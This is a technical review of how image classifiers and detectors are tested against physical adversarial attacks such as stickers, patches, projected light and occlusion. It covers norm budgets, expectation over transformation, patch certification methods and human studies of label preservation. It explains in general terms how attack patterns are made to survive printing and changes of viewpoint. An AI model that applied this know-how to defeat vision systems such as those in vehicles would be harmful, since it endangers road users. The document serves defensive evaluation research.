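# Testing image classifiers against large, structured changes to assess physical-world attacks

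## Why physical attacks make large changes to an image

A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an object or scene that makes a computer vision system misread camera images it would otherwise interpret correctly. For example, an attacker might put stickers on a road sign, wear a printed pattern or point a projector at a parked car. The usual robustness tests come from older research on image files, in which the attacker alters pixels by amounts too small to notice. A good score on those tests is weak evidence that a system can withstand stickers and shadows, in large part because of what happens to a pattern between the attacker's computer and the victim's camera.

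An image classifier computes a score for each label on a fixed list and returns the label with the highest score. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, writes this as F(x) = argmaxₖ fₖ(x), where x is the image and fₖ(x) is the score for label k. A plain classifier always returns a label from the list, even for a photograph of a blank wall.

For each object, a detector returns a box around the object, a confidence score and a category (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*). The software then discards boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold. An attacker can exploit this threshold in two ways, which Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, call hiding and appearing. In a hiding attack, the detector misses a real object because the attacker's pattern has pushed either the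 box confidence or the probability of the right category below the threshold. In an appearing attack, the detector reports an object that is not there. Cars and surveillance cameras mostly run detectors on video, so an attack that works on only one frame achieves little. Newer vision-language models, which take an image and a written request, can also locate objects. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested compact models of this kind against patches worn by a person and found that they can be as vulnerable as detectors.

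### Small changes and the standard test

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that the model gets it wrong, although people would still give it the original label. Call the original image x and the change δ, so that the model receives x + δ. To say how big δ is, researchers use a norm, a rule that turns a whole list of pixel changes into a single number. Three are common:

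- L-infinity, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any one pixel value.
- L2, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.
- L0, ‖δ‖₀, is the number of pixels that changed at all, by whatever amount.

The L-infinity, L2 and L0 norms can rank the same two changes in different orders. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, a faint change that moves every value by 8/255 has an L-infinity norm of 0.03, an L2 norm of about 12 and an L0 norm of 50,176, counted in pixels. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and moves each value inside it by 0.5 has an L-infinity norm of 0.5, an L2 norm of about 43 and an L0 norm of 2,500. The sticker is therefore about sixteen times larger than the faint change under L-infinity, but smaller under L0.

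The standard test fixes one norm and a cap on it, the norm budget ε, and then looks for the most damaging change under the cap. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the evaluator solves, for each test image,

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, θ is the model's parameters, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from y. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step changes the pixel values slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then moves the result back inside the budget if it falls outside. The model's score is the share of images it still labels correctly after the last step.

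Budgets are small by design. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) went no higher than 16 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness, because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if they perceive them at all. The norm is a rough proxy for human perception. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which builds attacks for all three norms, acknowledges that no distance metric measures perceived similarity perfectly.

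### From the file to the sensor

An attacker who wants a faint computed pattern to work on a real object has to print it and put it on a surface. A camera's lens and sensor then capture the pattern under whatever light falls on it.

Printing changes the colours. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The scanned colours were on average about 46 per cent less vivid than those in the original file. The surface then adds its own reflectance and gloss, and a curved surface also bends the pattern. Daylight, shade and lamps change the brightness further.

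Distance also damages an attack by removing detail. Shrestha and Mahima's team worked with a two-metre-wide decal, with 256 printed elements per side, on the roof of a vehicle viewed from above by a drone. At 5.6 centimetres of ground per image pixel, the decal spans about 36 pixels, so each pixel averages about seven elements in each direction, and any finer texture is lost before the model receives the image. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, describe the same blending when software resizes an image, as most vision systems do before running the model. Cameras also differ in how they process sensor data, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which those differences strongly affected whether a patch kept working.

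Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, pasted patches into image files and then stuck printed copies on the real objects. The detectors' average confidence in the true object was 0.97 with no patch, 0.66 with the pasted patch and 0.90 with the printed one. The printed patches lost most of the effect, even with an industrial printer and a camera half a metre away. The patches came from two stock methods at default settings, so a more careful attacker would probably preserve more of the effect. The same team photographed a still indoor scene at 30-second intervals. Between consecutive shots, 78 per cent of pixels changed, and the largest change in any pixel value averaged 75 steps out of 255. Two photographs of an untouched scene can therefore differ by far more than a budget of 16 allows.

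Random variation of this sort rarely causes a classifier to make mistakes, but it disrupts the faint pattern, which depends on many exact pixel values acting together. Kurakin and colleagues measured this as the destruction rate, the fraction of adversarial images that the model stops misclassifying after a transformation. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed few of them, under 5 per cent for two of the three attack methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80 or 90 per cent for the methods that build the pattern in many small steps. Images made by the simpler one-step method were more robust. Brightness changes probably do less damage because they shift neighbouring pixels together and leave the pattern's contrasts in place, while blur averages a pixel nudged up with a neighbour nudged down.

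Faint changes can sometimes survive printing and photographing. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) included a real printer and camera in the search, so that each step used a photograph of the latest printout. With a budget of 4 out of 255, ordinary PGD left three of six printed images correctly classified, while the version tuned through the printer left none. The test was narrow, with six images on flat paper, one printer and one phone, but it shows that an attacker can work around the losses when conditions stay fixed.

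Outdoors they do not hold still, and the attacker cannot redraw the pattern for each new view. *AdvScene* (2026), a study of how one patch performs across a reconstructed scene, makes the point that a patch is fixed once deployed while distance, pose and background keep changing. The usual answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Instead of optimising for one image, the attacker picks a range T of transformations t, draws samples from it, and looks for the altered input x′ that works best on average:

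maximise E over t ~ T of log P(y_target | t(x′))

where y_target is the wrong label the attacker wants, and a second term penalises visible difference from the original. For flat images the range covered rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, rescaling from 0.9 to 1.4 times, shifts in position, small brightness changes and noise. The method promises nothing about views outside the chosen range. It also has a price, and for the present subject the price matters most: Athalye and colleagues found that the wider the range of views, the larger the perturbation generally has to be.

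An attacker who wants a pattern to still work when a camera photographs it from many positions has good reason to make it strong and coarse. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) note in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* that designers often make physical attacks visible so that cameras can capture them. Many attackers also don't need to hide. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) argued in *Adversarial Patch* that many systems run with nobody checking each image, and that a person who notices an odd sticker may take it for art.

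### The families of structured change

A large perturbation far exceeds the usual norm budgets and is often easy to see. A structured perturbation takes a form set by a physical or geometric process, which rules out most arbitrary rearrangements of pixels. Perturbations in physical attacks are usually both large and structured, and the main families of attack differ in where they introduce the change along the path from object to sensor.

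Some attackers alter objects in the scene. An adversarial patch is a printed or pasted region with a pattern optimised to make a model fail. Brown and colleagues put a sticker on a table next to a banana, and the classifier's label changed from "banana" to "toaster". A patch is easy to print and stick on, but it tends to work only from a limited set of angles and fits poorly on curved surfaces. Whole-surface textures avoid these problems by covering the entire object, as when someone wraps a car in patterned vinyl.

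An attacker can use light to change how an object looks without marking it, for example by projecting a pattern onto a stop sign or standing where their shadow falls across it. Strong ambient light washes out the pattern or shadow. Newer models can also be affected. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) used controlled lighting to disrupt vision-language models in real scenes. Colour filters change the image at the camera instead. A tinted transparent film over the lens visibly changes nearly every pixel, but the change can be described with a few numbers.

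Rotation and changes in viewpoint need no added material. A lorry lying on its side after a crash is still recognisable to a person, but almost every pixel differs from the upright view. The last family is weather-like occlusion, such as mud on a sign or raindrops on a lens. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists debris on the sign or the camera among the ordinary conditions that a road-sign attack has to survive. Debris, shadows and odd angles can also cause the failure without an attacker, so testing these families tells an evaluator something about accidents as well as attacks.

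Every test of a classifier on changed images depends on label preservation, meaning that people would still give the changed image its original label. This is safe to assume when pixel values change by 4 steps out of 255, but a person needs to check it when mud covers half of a sign.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A result means little without its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack, which is harder). Early work assumed the attacker could feed files straight into the model. Eykholt and colleagues instead assumed the attacker could reach the road sign but not the car's computer. Such an attacker cannot alter the background behind the sign, which rules out the many digital attacks that spread their changes over the whole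 image.

An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box access, which includes its structure and parameters, to black-box access, which includes at most its answers. Eykholt and colleagues defend white-box tests, which may look unrealistically generous to the attacker, by arguing that attackers can reverse-engineer a close approximation of a product's model and that defenders ought to plan for a capable opponent. Attackers without white-box access commonly use a transfer attack, in which they build the pattern on a surrogate model they can inspect and then use it on the target model. Brown and colleagues tested this by optimising a single patch on four classifiers and testing it on a fifth.

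The usual headline number is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested images or runs in which the attack achieves its goal. Its meaning depends on which images are counted and what the attack is compared with. Shrestha and colleagues include a vehicle only if the model found it before they applied the decal, because otherwise the attack would be credited with failures it did not cause. A comparison is needed because even a blank sticker covers part of an object. In the same experiments, a detector called FCOS failed on 6.8 per cent of vehicles carrying an optimised decal and 4.9 per cent of those carrying a plain decal of the same size, so most of the success rate was not due to the pattern. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* corrects for this by counting only images in which the model still finds the person behind a matching grey rectangle. Subtracting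 the failure rate under the same conditions without the attack gives the attack gain, which is usually a more accurate measure of the attack's effect.

### From 2013 to 2018

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues, and separately Biggio and colleagues, showed that small, calculated changes to an input could make a trained model fail, and in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues published a one-step method for computing them. Attacks stayed within digital files until 2016, when Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone, and Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames. Those two papers mark the split between the traditions, since Kurakin's group could change every pixel slightly, while Sharif's could make unlimited changes to the frames alone. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues formulated the norm-bounded test, and researchers disputed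 whether adversarial examples mattered outdoors. Lu and colleagues found that altered road signs did not fool standard detectors and titled a paper "No need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles". By the end of that year, Athalye and colleagues had 3D-printed an adversarial turtle, Eykholt and colleagues had put stickers on a stop sign, and Brown and colleagues had published the adversarial patch. By the end of 2018 Zhao and colleagues were testing detectors outdoors over a range of distances and angles.

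Defences and benchmarks have mostly dealt with small changes to an image, but deployed cameras face changes that are large, structured and often visible. This leaves evaluators with two questions. How can they measure robustness to such changes when a norm budget no longer defines which changes are allowed? And how well does that measurement, usually taken on a single model in arranged conditions, predict failure in a deployed system?

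## What norm budgets and patch certificates can prove

The standard test measures a model against every change up to a stated size. An evaluator can first calculate how large stickers and shadows are on the same scale to judge whether a good score applies to them.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker who may move each value by up to 4/255 can produce an L2 change of at most

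(4/255) × √150,528 ≈ 0.0157 × 388 ≈ 6.1

The sticker measured earlier, a 50-by-50-pixel patch covering about 5 per cent of such an image, has an L2 size of about 43, seven times the 6.1 that the budget allows. At the same strength, the patch would have to shrink to about 7 by 7 pixels to bring its L2 size within 6.1, and it would still break the limit of 4/255 per value.

Brightening the whole image by 0.1 without the patch, as a slightly longer exposure might, produces a change with an L2 size of 0.1 × 388 ≈ 39, nearly the same as the patch. People would still give the photograph the same label, and a competent classifier should too. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) similarly point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that moving a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most pictures, is a large change in any of the usual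 norms.

The size of a change therefore does not show whether it is dangerous. A guarantee at 4/255 covers neither the patch nor the brightening, so a model with that guarantee could be fooled by every sticker or by none.

### The case against norm budgets, and the reply

Gilmer and colleagues made a wider complaint about the many papers that proposed defences against small changes and gave security as the reason.

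1. An input is adversarial because an attacker designed it to cause a mistake. It need not resemble any earlier input.
2. Anyone who claims to improve security therefore owes a realistic account of what attackers can do, preferably drawn from a system that somebody would want to attack.
3. Nearly every defence paper in their survey used a single rule instead. The attacker receives an image drawn at random and may add a change whose norm is at most ε.
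4. This rule comes closest to describing an attacker whose changes nobody must be able to notice, and they could find no compelling real case of such an attacker.
5. Even for that attacker, the norm is a poor measure of what people notice.
6. Robustness under the rule therefore has no clear relationship to security.

The fourth premise carries most of the weight. To support it, they sort attackers into five classes by how much freedom they have:

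- *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker gets an image they did not choose and must change it without anyone being able to tell.
- *Content-preserving perturbation.* The attacker still does not choose the image but may change it visibly, provided the content survives. People who stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop or re-film the picture, because their viewers will put up with it.
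- *Non-suspicious input.* The attacker may present anything that looks genuine to a person, such as a disguised face that has to get past both a camera and a guard.
- *Content-constrained input.* The attacker may build anything that delivers a payload. Email spam is the familiar case.
- *Unconstrained input.* The attacker may present anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

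Most attacks with stickers, shadows and wrapped vehicles belong to the content-preserving class, since the altered object, such as a stop sign, has to remain the same kind of object. Some physical attackers have more freedom because they can choose which sign to attack and at what time of day. An appearing attack has no original object to preserve.

In the paper's best-known example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could put a bag over it or knock it down, without knowing anything about machine learning. In another, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Many defences against small changes raise the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier.

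The stop-sign case is weaker than it looks, because road crews will notice a flattened sign, while a sign that only cameras misread may stay up for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack may last longer. Their experiment with handwritten digits is more persuasive. They tested the strongest defended model at the time for MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Mądry and colleagues had trained this model to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value. Its accuracy fell to zero when Gilmer and colleagues altered only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the changes, and left the digit alone. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the model, after a median of six tries.

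Part of the reply comes from the same paper. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote it, had helped introduce the norm test as a toy problem that was easy to score and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. Scoring is easy because a very small change cannot alter the right answer, so nobody has to relabel the test images. Defenders can add that a model must pass the test to resist a stronger attacker who may make any change that preserves the content, because that attacker may also make tiny changes.

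That is correct for an attacker who can edit the image file, but not for one who uses a sticker and cannot change the pixels around it. A model could fail the norm test badly and still withstand every sticker of a given size. The norm test is a useful diagnostic for physical attacks, but passing it is not a logical prerequisite for withstanding them.

Experiments are needed to find out whether solutions to the toy problem carry over. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers against L-infinity changes of increasing size, then tested them on six attacks left out of the training, including simulated fog, simulated snow and elastic warping. A score of 100 means that a model did as well as models trained against the attack in question. An undefended model averaged 14.0 over the six attacks. Training with a budget of 4 steps out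 of 255 raised the average to 42.3, but a budget of 32 raised it only to 31.8. The model trained with the larger budget scored higher against L-infinity attacks, at 88.1 compared with 72.1, but its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 70.8 per cent compared with 83.9. An evaluator who chose between these two models by L-infinity score alone would therefore have picked the one that did worse on both the six other attacks and unaltered images.

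### Models that ignore too much

A norm ball is the set of all images within a budget ε of the original. Raising ε enough to include patches and brightness shifts also brings in images whose correct label differs from the original's.

Painting in the left side of the 3 on a 30 speed-limit sign changes the sign to 80. If the new strokes turn 200 white pixels black, the L2 change is √600, or about 24, which is smaller than the harmless brightening above. A model that keeps its answer of 30 everywhere within an L2 distance of 43 will therefore misclassify the altered sign.

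Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues called this kind of failure, in which the human answer changes but the model's does not, excessive invariance. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, discusses these invariance-based adversarial examples alongside the more familiar sensitivity-based ones. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) explains that in a sensitivity-based example, the model's answer changes but the human answer stays the same.

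Once ε is large enough, no training method can make a model label every image correctly and also give the same answer everywhere within ε of each image. Suppose image x has the true label A, image x* has the true label B, and the two lie within ε of each other. If the model labels x correctly and gives the same answer everywhere within ε of x, it wrongly labels x* as A. The conflict also arises when x and x* are up to 2ε apart, because their midpoint is within ε of both and the model would have to give it both labels.

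Addepalli and colleagues show the effect of larger norm budgets on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten categories. They treat changes of 8/255 as imperceptible. At 16/255 some attacked pictures start to look like another category, and at 32/255 many do. One frog, attacked at 16/255, looks partly like a deer, yet standard adversarial training would still push the model to answer "frog". Only experiments with people can measure how often they change their answers at a given size. When Addepalli and colleagues trained with the usual PGD method at 16/255 instead of 8/255, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 81 to 65 per cent. Gilmer and colleagues found the same limit with images of digits, because any norm ball large enough to include the background changes would also include images of other digits.

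### The worst case over a stated set of changes

An evaluator can avoid this by stating which changes count, instead of how large they may be. Let T be a set of transformations, such as all rotations of up to 20 degrees or all positions of a given sticker, and let O(x) be the label that people would give to image x. The set preserves the label of x if O(t(x)) = O(x) for every t in T. For N test images with labels yᵢ, the robust accuracy of model F is

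R(T) = (1/N) × Σᵢ min over t in T of 1[F(t(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

where the bracketed term is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. An image adds to the score only if the model gets it right under every transformation in the set. The norm test is the special case in which T contains every added change δ with norm at most ε. Unlike expectation over transformation, which averages over views, R(T) depends on the single worst case for each image.

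The evaluator has to choose T to suit the images. A cat rotated 180 degrees is still a cat, but the same rotation turns a 6 into a 9 and reverses the arrow on a one-way sign.

When T has only a few parameters, R(T) is nearly as easy to compute as ordinary accuracy. With 41 rotation angles and 21 brightness levels, an evaluator can test all 861 versions of each picture, leaving only the values between grid points unchecked. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels, however, has 7,500 values with 256 levels each and fits into a 224 by 224 image in 30,625 positions. That is too many combinations to test, so the evaluator has to search for ones that cause errors and may miss some. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on R(T), and often a loose one. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later attacks had shown to be less robust than first reported.

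A certificate supplies the missing lower limit on R(T). Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no attack in T can succeed. R(T) lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the best known attack. Training on patched images may raise both figures, but training alone does not certify any image.

### Counting votes

For patches, T is easy to write down even though nobody can search all of it. The attacker picks a region, replaces everything inside and leaves every other pixel alone:

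x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z

Here P is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, z is whatever the attacker chooses, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Since z is arbitrary, the size of the pixel changes no longer matters, and a proof only has to account for where the patch can reach.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) bases its certificate on a vote count. A network tries to classify the image from a vertical band s pixels wide, with the rest blanked out. It repeats this with the band starting at each column in turn, wrapping round at the right-hand edge, so an image w columns wide yields w votes. The label with the most votes is the final answer.

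Suppose a patch m columns wide covers columns j to j + m − 1. A band that starts at column i covers columns i to i + s − 1, and the two overlap only if i lies between j − s + 1 and j + m − 1, which gives m + s − 1 starting positions. Every other band contains no attacked pixel, so the network's output on it cannot change. With m = 5 and s = 4, the attacker can alter at most 8 votes.

Each altered vote can take one from the leading label and give one to a rival, which narrows the lead by two. Eight altered votes can therefore close a gap of 16, so a lead of more than 16 is safe. A lead of exactly 16 could end in a tie, which the method resolves in favour of the label that comes earlier on the list, so the leading label is safe only if it comes before its rival. CIFAR-10 images are 32 columns wide and give 32 votes. If only two labels receive votes and every band casts one, 25 against 7 is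 enough for a certificate, and 24 against 8 is the borderline case. The count does not depend on the patch's height, so the proof also covers a strip five columns wide that runs from top to bottom.

The method works because it keeps the retained pixels together. An earlier certificate by Levine and Feizi kept randomly scattered pixels, which are more likely to land on a patch. In an 8 by 8 image with a 3 by 3 patch, four scattered pixels include an attacked one 46 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a single 2 by 2 block. There are also few enough bands for the software to try them all, so the smoothing is called "derandomised" because its result is an exact count, not an estimate from random samples.

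A narrow band shows very little of the picture, which limits accuracy. Against 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached a certified accuracy of 57.6 per cent, with a clean accuracy (on unattacked images) of 83.8 per cent. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, certified accuracy against 42 by 42 patches was 13.9 per cent. The classifier's clean accuracy there was 44.6 per cent, too low for most people to deploy it.

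### Covering the patch twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead hides a small part of the image and keeps the rest, so it can use any ordinary classifier. The masks must overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it lies. For a 32 by 32 pixel patch on a 224 by 224 image, the default 6 by 6 grid gives masks of 64 by 64 pixels, placed at most 33 pixels apart.

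It is easy to cover the patch but hard to tell which of the 36 masks covers it, because the attacker may control the model's answer under all the others. PatchCleanser addresses this in two rounds. In the first, it applies each mask in turn and, if all the answers agree, returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each answer that differs from the majority, keeps the mask that produced it and adds a second mask, trying each one in turn. If all the two-mask answers match the minority answer, PatchCleanser returns that answer. Otherwise, it discards it. If it discards every minority answer, it returns the majority answer.

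The certificate requires the model to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs of identical masks. With 36 masks, the evaluator checks 666 distinct pairs. When a mask covers the patch, the masked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the evaluator already knows the model's output. The procedure could return a wrong label in only three ways, and this requirement rules out all three.

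- All first-round answers agree on a wrong label. This cannot happen, because the mask that covers the patch produces the right one.
- A wrong dissenter survives the second round. This cannot happen either, because one of the second masks covers the patch and produces the right label, which breaks the agreement.
- The software discards every dissenter and a wrong majority stands. In that case the right label was itself a dissenter. Under the mask that covers the patch, every second mask also gives the right label, so the software would have returned it.

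A patch certificate doesn't require the evaluator to run an attack. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1 per cent of test images against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture, with a clean accuracy of 83.9 per cent. The best earlier method certified 26.0 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 54.6 per cent. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1 per cent for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5 per cent for one of 112 by 112, a quarter of the image. The patch in the worked example covers 5 per cent of the image, which puts it between the 2 per cent patch and the 64 by 64 one. The most accurate setting took about 0.67 seconds per image. A faster setting took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3 per cent.

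### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The highest recent figures come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports a certified accuracy of 75.5 per cent on ImageNet against patches covering 2 per cent of the image. It uses a single round of masks, arranged so that any patch lies wholly under at least k of them. If the classifier's labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the software returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

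I would not put this figure beside PatchCleanser's, and neither should an evaluator.

The paper's four theorems establish that the masks cover every possible patch position, but not that the vote returns the true label. Suppose the k covering masks all yield the true label, and the attacker makes one further mask yield it too while the rest agree on a wrong label. The true label now appears k + 1 times, so the exact-count rule no longer applies and the majority vote returns the wrong label. PatchCleanser's second round is designed to prevent this. Xiang and colleagues also measured a weaker guarantee, that the software will detect an attack, which needs only one round of masks. They got 74.3 per cent for the same patch size. The CertMask figure may be closer to this weaker kind of guarantee.

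The proofs above start from a clean test image, but once a product is in use, nobody knows whether an incoming photograph already carries a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap. An evaluator could try the two-mask check on that photograph, using the model's own answer in place of the unknown true label. Zhou and colleagues prove that this fails when a patch has fooled the model on an image whose clean version passes the check. The mask that covers the patch restores the answer the model gave on the clean image, so the answers disagree and the software cannot issue a certificate.

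Their method, MRCert, uses up to four masks at once and treats clean and patched inputs differently. They attacked 500 ImageNet images. Among those where the patch fooled the underlying model, MRCert recovered and certified the right label for 35.1 per cent with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and for 24.8 per cent with patches of 32 by 32. PatchCURE, an earlier masking method, certified none. The extra masks worsen performance on clean images, as the table shows.

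| Method on ImageNet | Patch (pixels) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser (Xiang and colleagues) | 32 × 32 | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE, as run by Zhou and colleagues | 16 × 16 | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| PatchCURE, as run by Zhou and colleagues | 32 × 32 | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert (Zhou and colleagues) | 16 × 16 | 81.3% | 57.8% |
| MRCert (Zhou and colleagues) | 32 × 32 | 81.3% | 39.5% |

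A patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers only half a per cent of the image. The best methods with a complete proof still fail to certify at least a third of ImageNet photographs against a patch the size of a conspicuous sticker.

A warning may be enough for a system that can slow down or hand over to a person. Certified detection guarantees that any patched version of an image that gets a wrong label will also set off an alarm. One round of masks is enough to prove this. If every masked copy of the clean image gets the true label, then a wrong label on a patched copy must differ from the label it gets when a mask covers the patch. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to images where some masked copies get a wrong label, provided the model has low confidence in those labels. On ImageNet with 2 per cent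 patches, its method cuts the gap between clean and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1. But an alarm that always goes off would certify every image, so this figure is hard to interpret without the rate of warnings on clean images. An attacker can also set off the alarm on purpose, which may be enough to disable a driverless vehicle.

### What the proofs assume

All these certificates assume a maximum patch size in pixels, but a physical sticker's size in pixels depends on its distance from the camera. A sticker that fills 32 by 32 pixels at 20 metres fills 64 by 64 at 10 metres at the same zoom. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 62.1 per cent for the smaller size and 46.1 per cent for the larger. A system that first crops the sign and scales it to a standard size mostly avoids this problem, because the sticker's share of the crop stays about the same.

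Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. Xiang and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet images against any rectangle covering up to 1 per cent of the picture, and certified accuracy was 49.8 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for a square of that area. It was 45.8 per cent for two separate 1 per cent squares, compared with 63.2 per cent for a single 2 per cent square. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises the same concern about medical images, in which artefacts can be irregular, overlap or appear in several places.

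The proofs also require every pixel outside the patch to stay unchanged. They therefore don't cover coloured light, a film over the lens, a new viewpoint, a full vehicle wrap, or any shadow larger than the assumed patch. A sticker also spreads a little when software resizes the image, but an evaluator can allow for that by assuming a somewhat larger patch. Xiang and colleagues found that PatchCleanser still beat all earlier methods when they assumed a patch four times the real area.

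Certified accuracy is measured on a set of labelled test images. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee the answer for an individual image outside the test set. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends patch certificates to classifiers that label several objects in one image, also uses certification only for evaluation. Certified accuracy on sharp daytime photographs is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform in rain at dusk. MRCert does issue certificates for incoming images, but they mean only that a patch has not changed the answer, so a certified answer is still wrong if the model would have misclassified the clean scene.

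The last assumption brings back the problem of excessive invariance. A patch certificate covers anything that could appear in the region, including content that changes what the picture shows. The strokes that turned 30 into 80 fit inside a 32 by 32 square. If a model is certified on the original sign, it must still output 30 after someone paints them in, which is a success under the proof's terms. A 112 by 112 patch could hold a complete photograph of a different object. An evaluator needs to know which of the covered changes would leave people's answer the same before treating a certificate as evidence of safety.

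## Human studies of whether the right answer has changed

Evaluators can't interpret a classifier's score on altered images without asking people what those images show. Suppose an evaluator adds stickers to 100 photographs of road signs, and the classifier changes its answer for 60 of them. If the stickers made 20 of those 60 signs unreadable or turned them into different signs, only 40 of the new answers are clear mistakes. The classifier may also have kept its old answer on signs that people would now read differently, and the test would count those as successes.

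Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, in *SCOOTER* (2025), write the condition for label preservation as

argmax over y of P_H(y | x) = argmax over y of P_H(y | x′)

where P_H(y | x) is the share of people who give image x the label y. The most popular label has to stay the same, which is a lenient rule. If four raters in ten read an altered sign as 30, three read it as 80 and three cannot tell, then 30 is still the most popular answer, although most of the raters failed to read the sign. For road signs, an evaluator should also require that the share of people giving the original label hardly falls.

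Showing that nearly everyone would still give a changed image its original label takes many raters. If twenty people all give the original label, the evaluator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 86 per cent of people would do so, because 0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05. Raising that lower bound to 95 per cent takes about 60 unanimous answers.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

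Researchers often defend a visible attack by calling it natural, stealthy or imperceptible, as if these words meant the same thing and also settled the label. Four questions put to a person separate the properties involved:

- *Unnoticed:* has anyone altered this?
- *Natural-looking:* might you come across this in daily life?
- *Unsuspicious:* do you think someone did this to cause harm?
- *Label-preserving:* what is this?

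The table gives the likely answers for three alterations.

| Property | Graffiti-like sticker on a stop sign | Photograph of a car, recoloured | Speed-limit sign half covered in mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed | No | Often, if nobody has seen the original | No |
| Natural-looking | Usually | Yes for a common paint colour, no if the colour spills onto the road | Yes |
| Unsuspicious | Usually | Usually | Yes |
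| Label-preserving | Yes, if the word stays legible | Yes for "car", perhaps not for "taxi" | No, if the mud hides a digit |

The muddy sign looks natural, but it may be useless for testing the classifier because people can't read it either. People can still read the sign with the sticker on it, so it makes a fair test even though the sticker is easy to notice.

As Gilmer and colleagues argued, an attacker seldom needs the change to go unnoticed. The attacker usually needs to avoid making anyone suspicious enough to remove it before the target passes. A natural look helps but is not essential.

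Label preservation matters most to the evaluator. An attacker who only wants a car to miss a sign can smear mud over it, but a miss caused by poor visibility doesn't reveal a flaw in the model. For an appearing attack, the condition is instead that people see no sign where the detector reports one.

### Whether people can spot the alteration

SCOOTER is a procedure for testing the first property. Its authors define an unrestricted adversarial example, one made without a norm budget, by three conditions. The most popular human label stays the same, the model's answer differs from that label, and people rate altered images as about as real as unaltered ones:

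|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

Here R is a rating from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), E is the average, and Δ is the largest difference that still counts as negligible.

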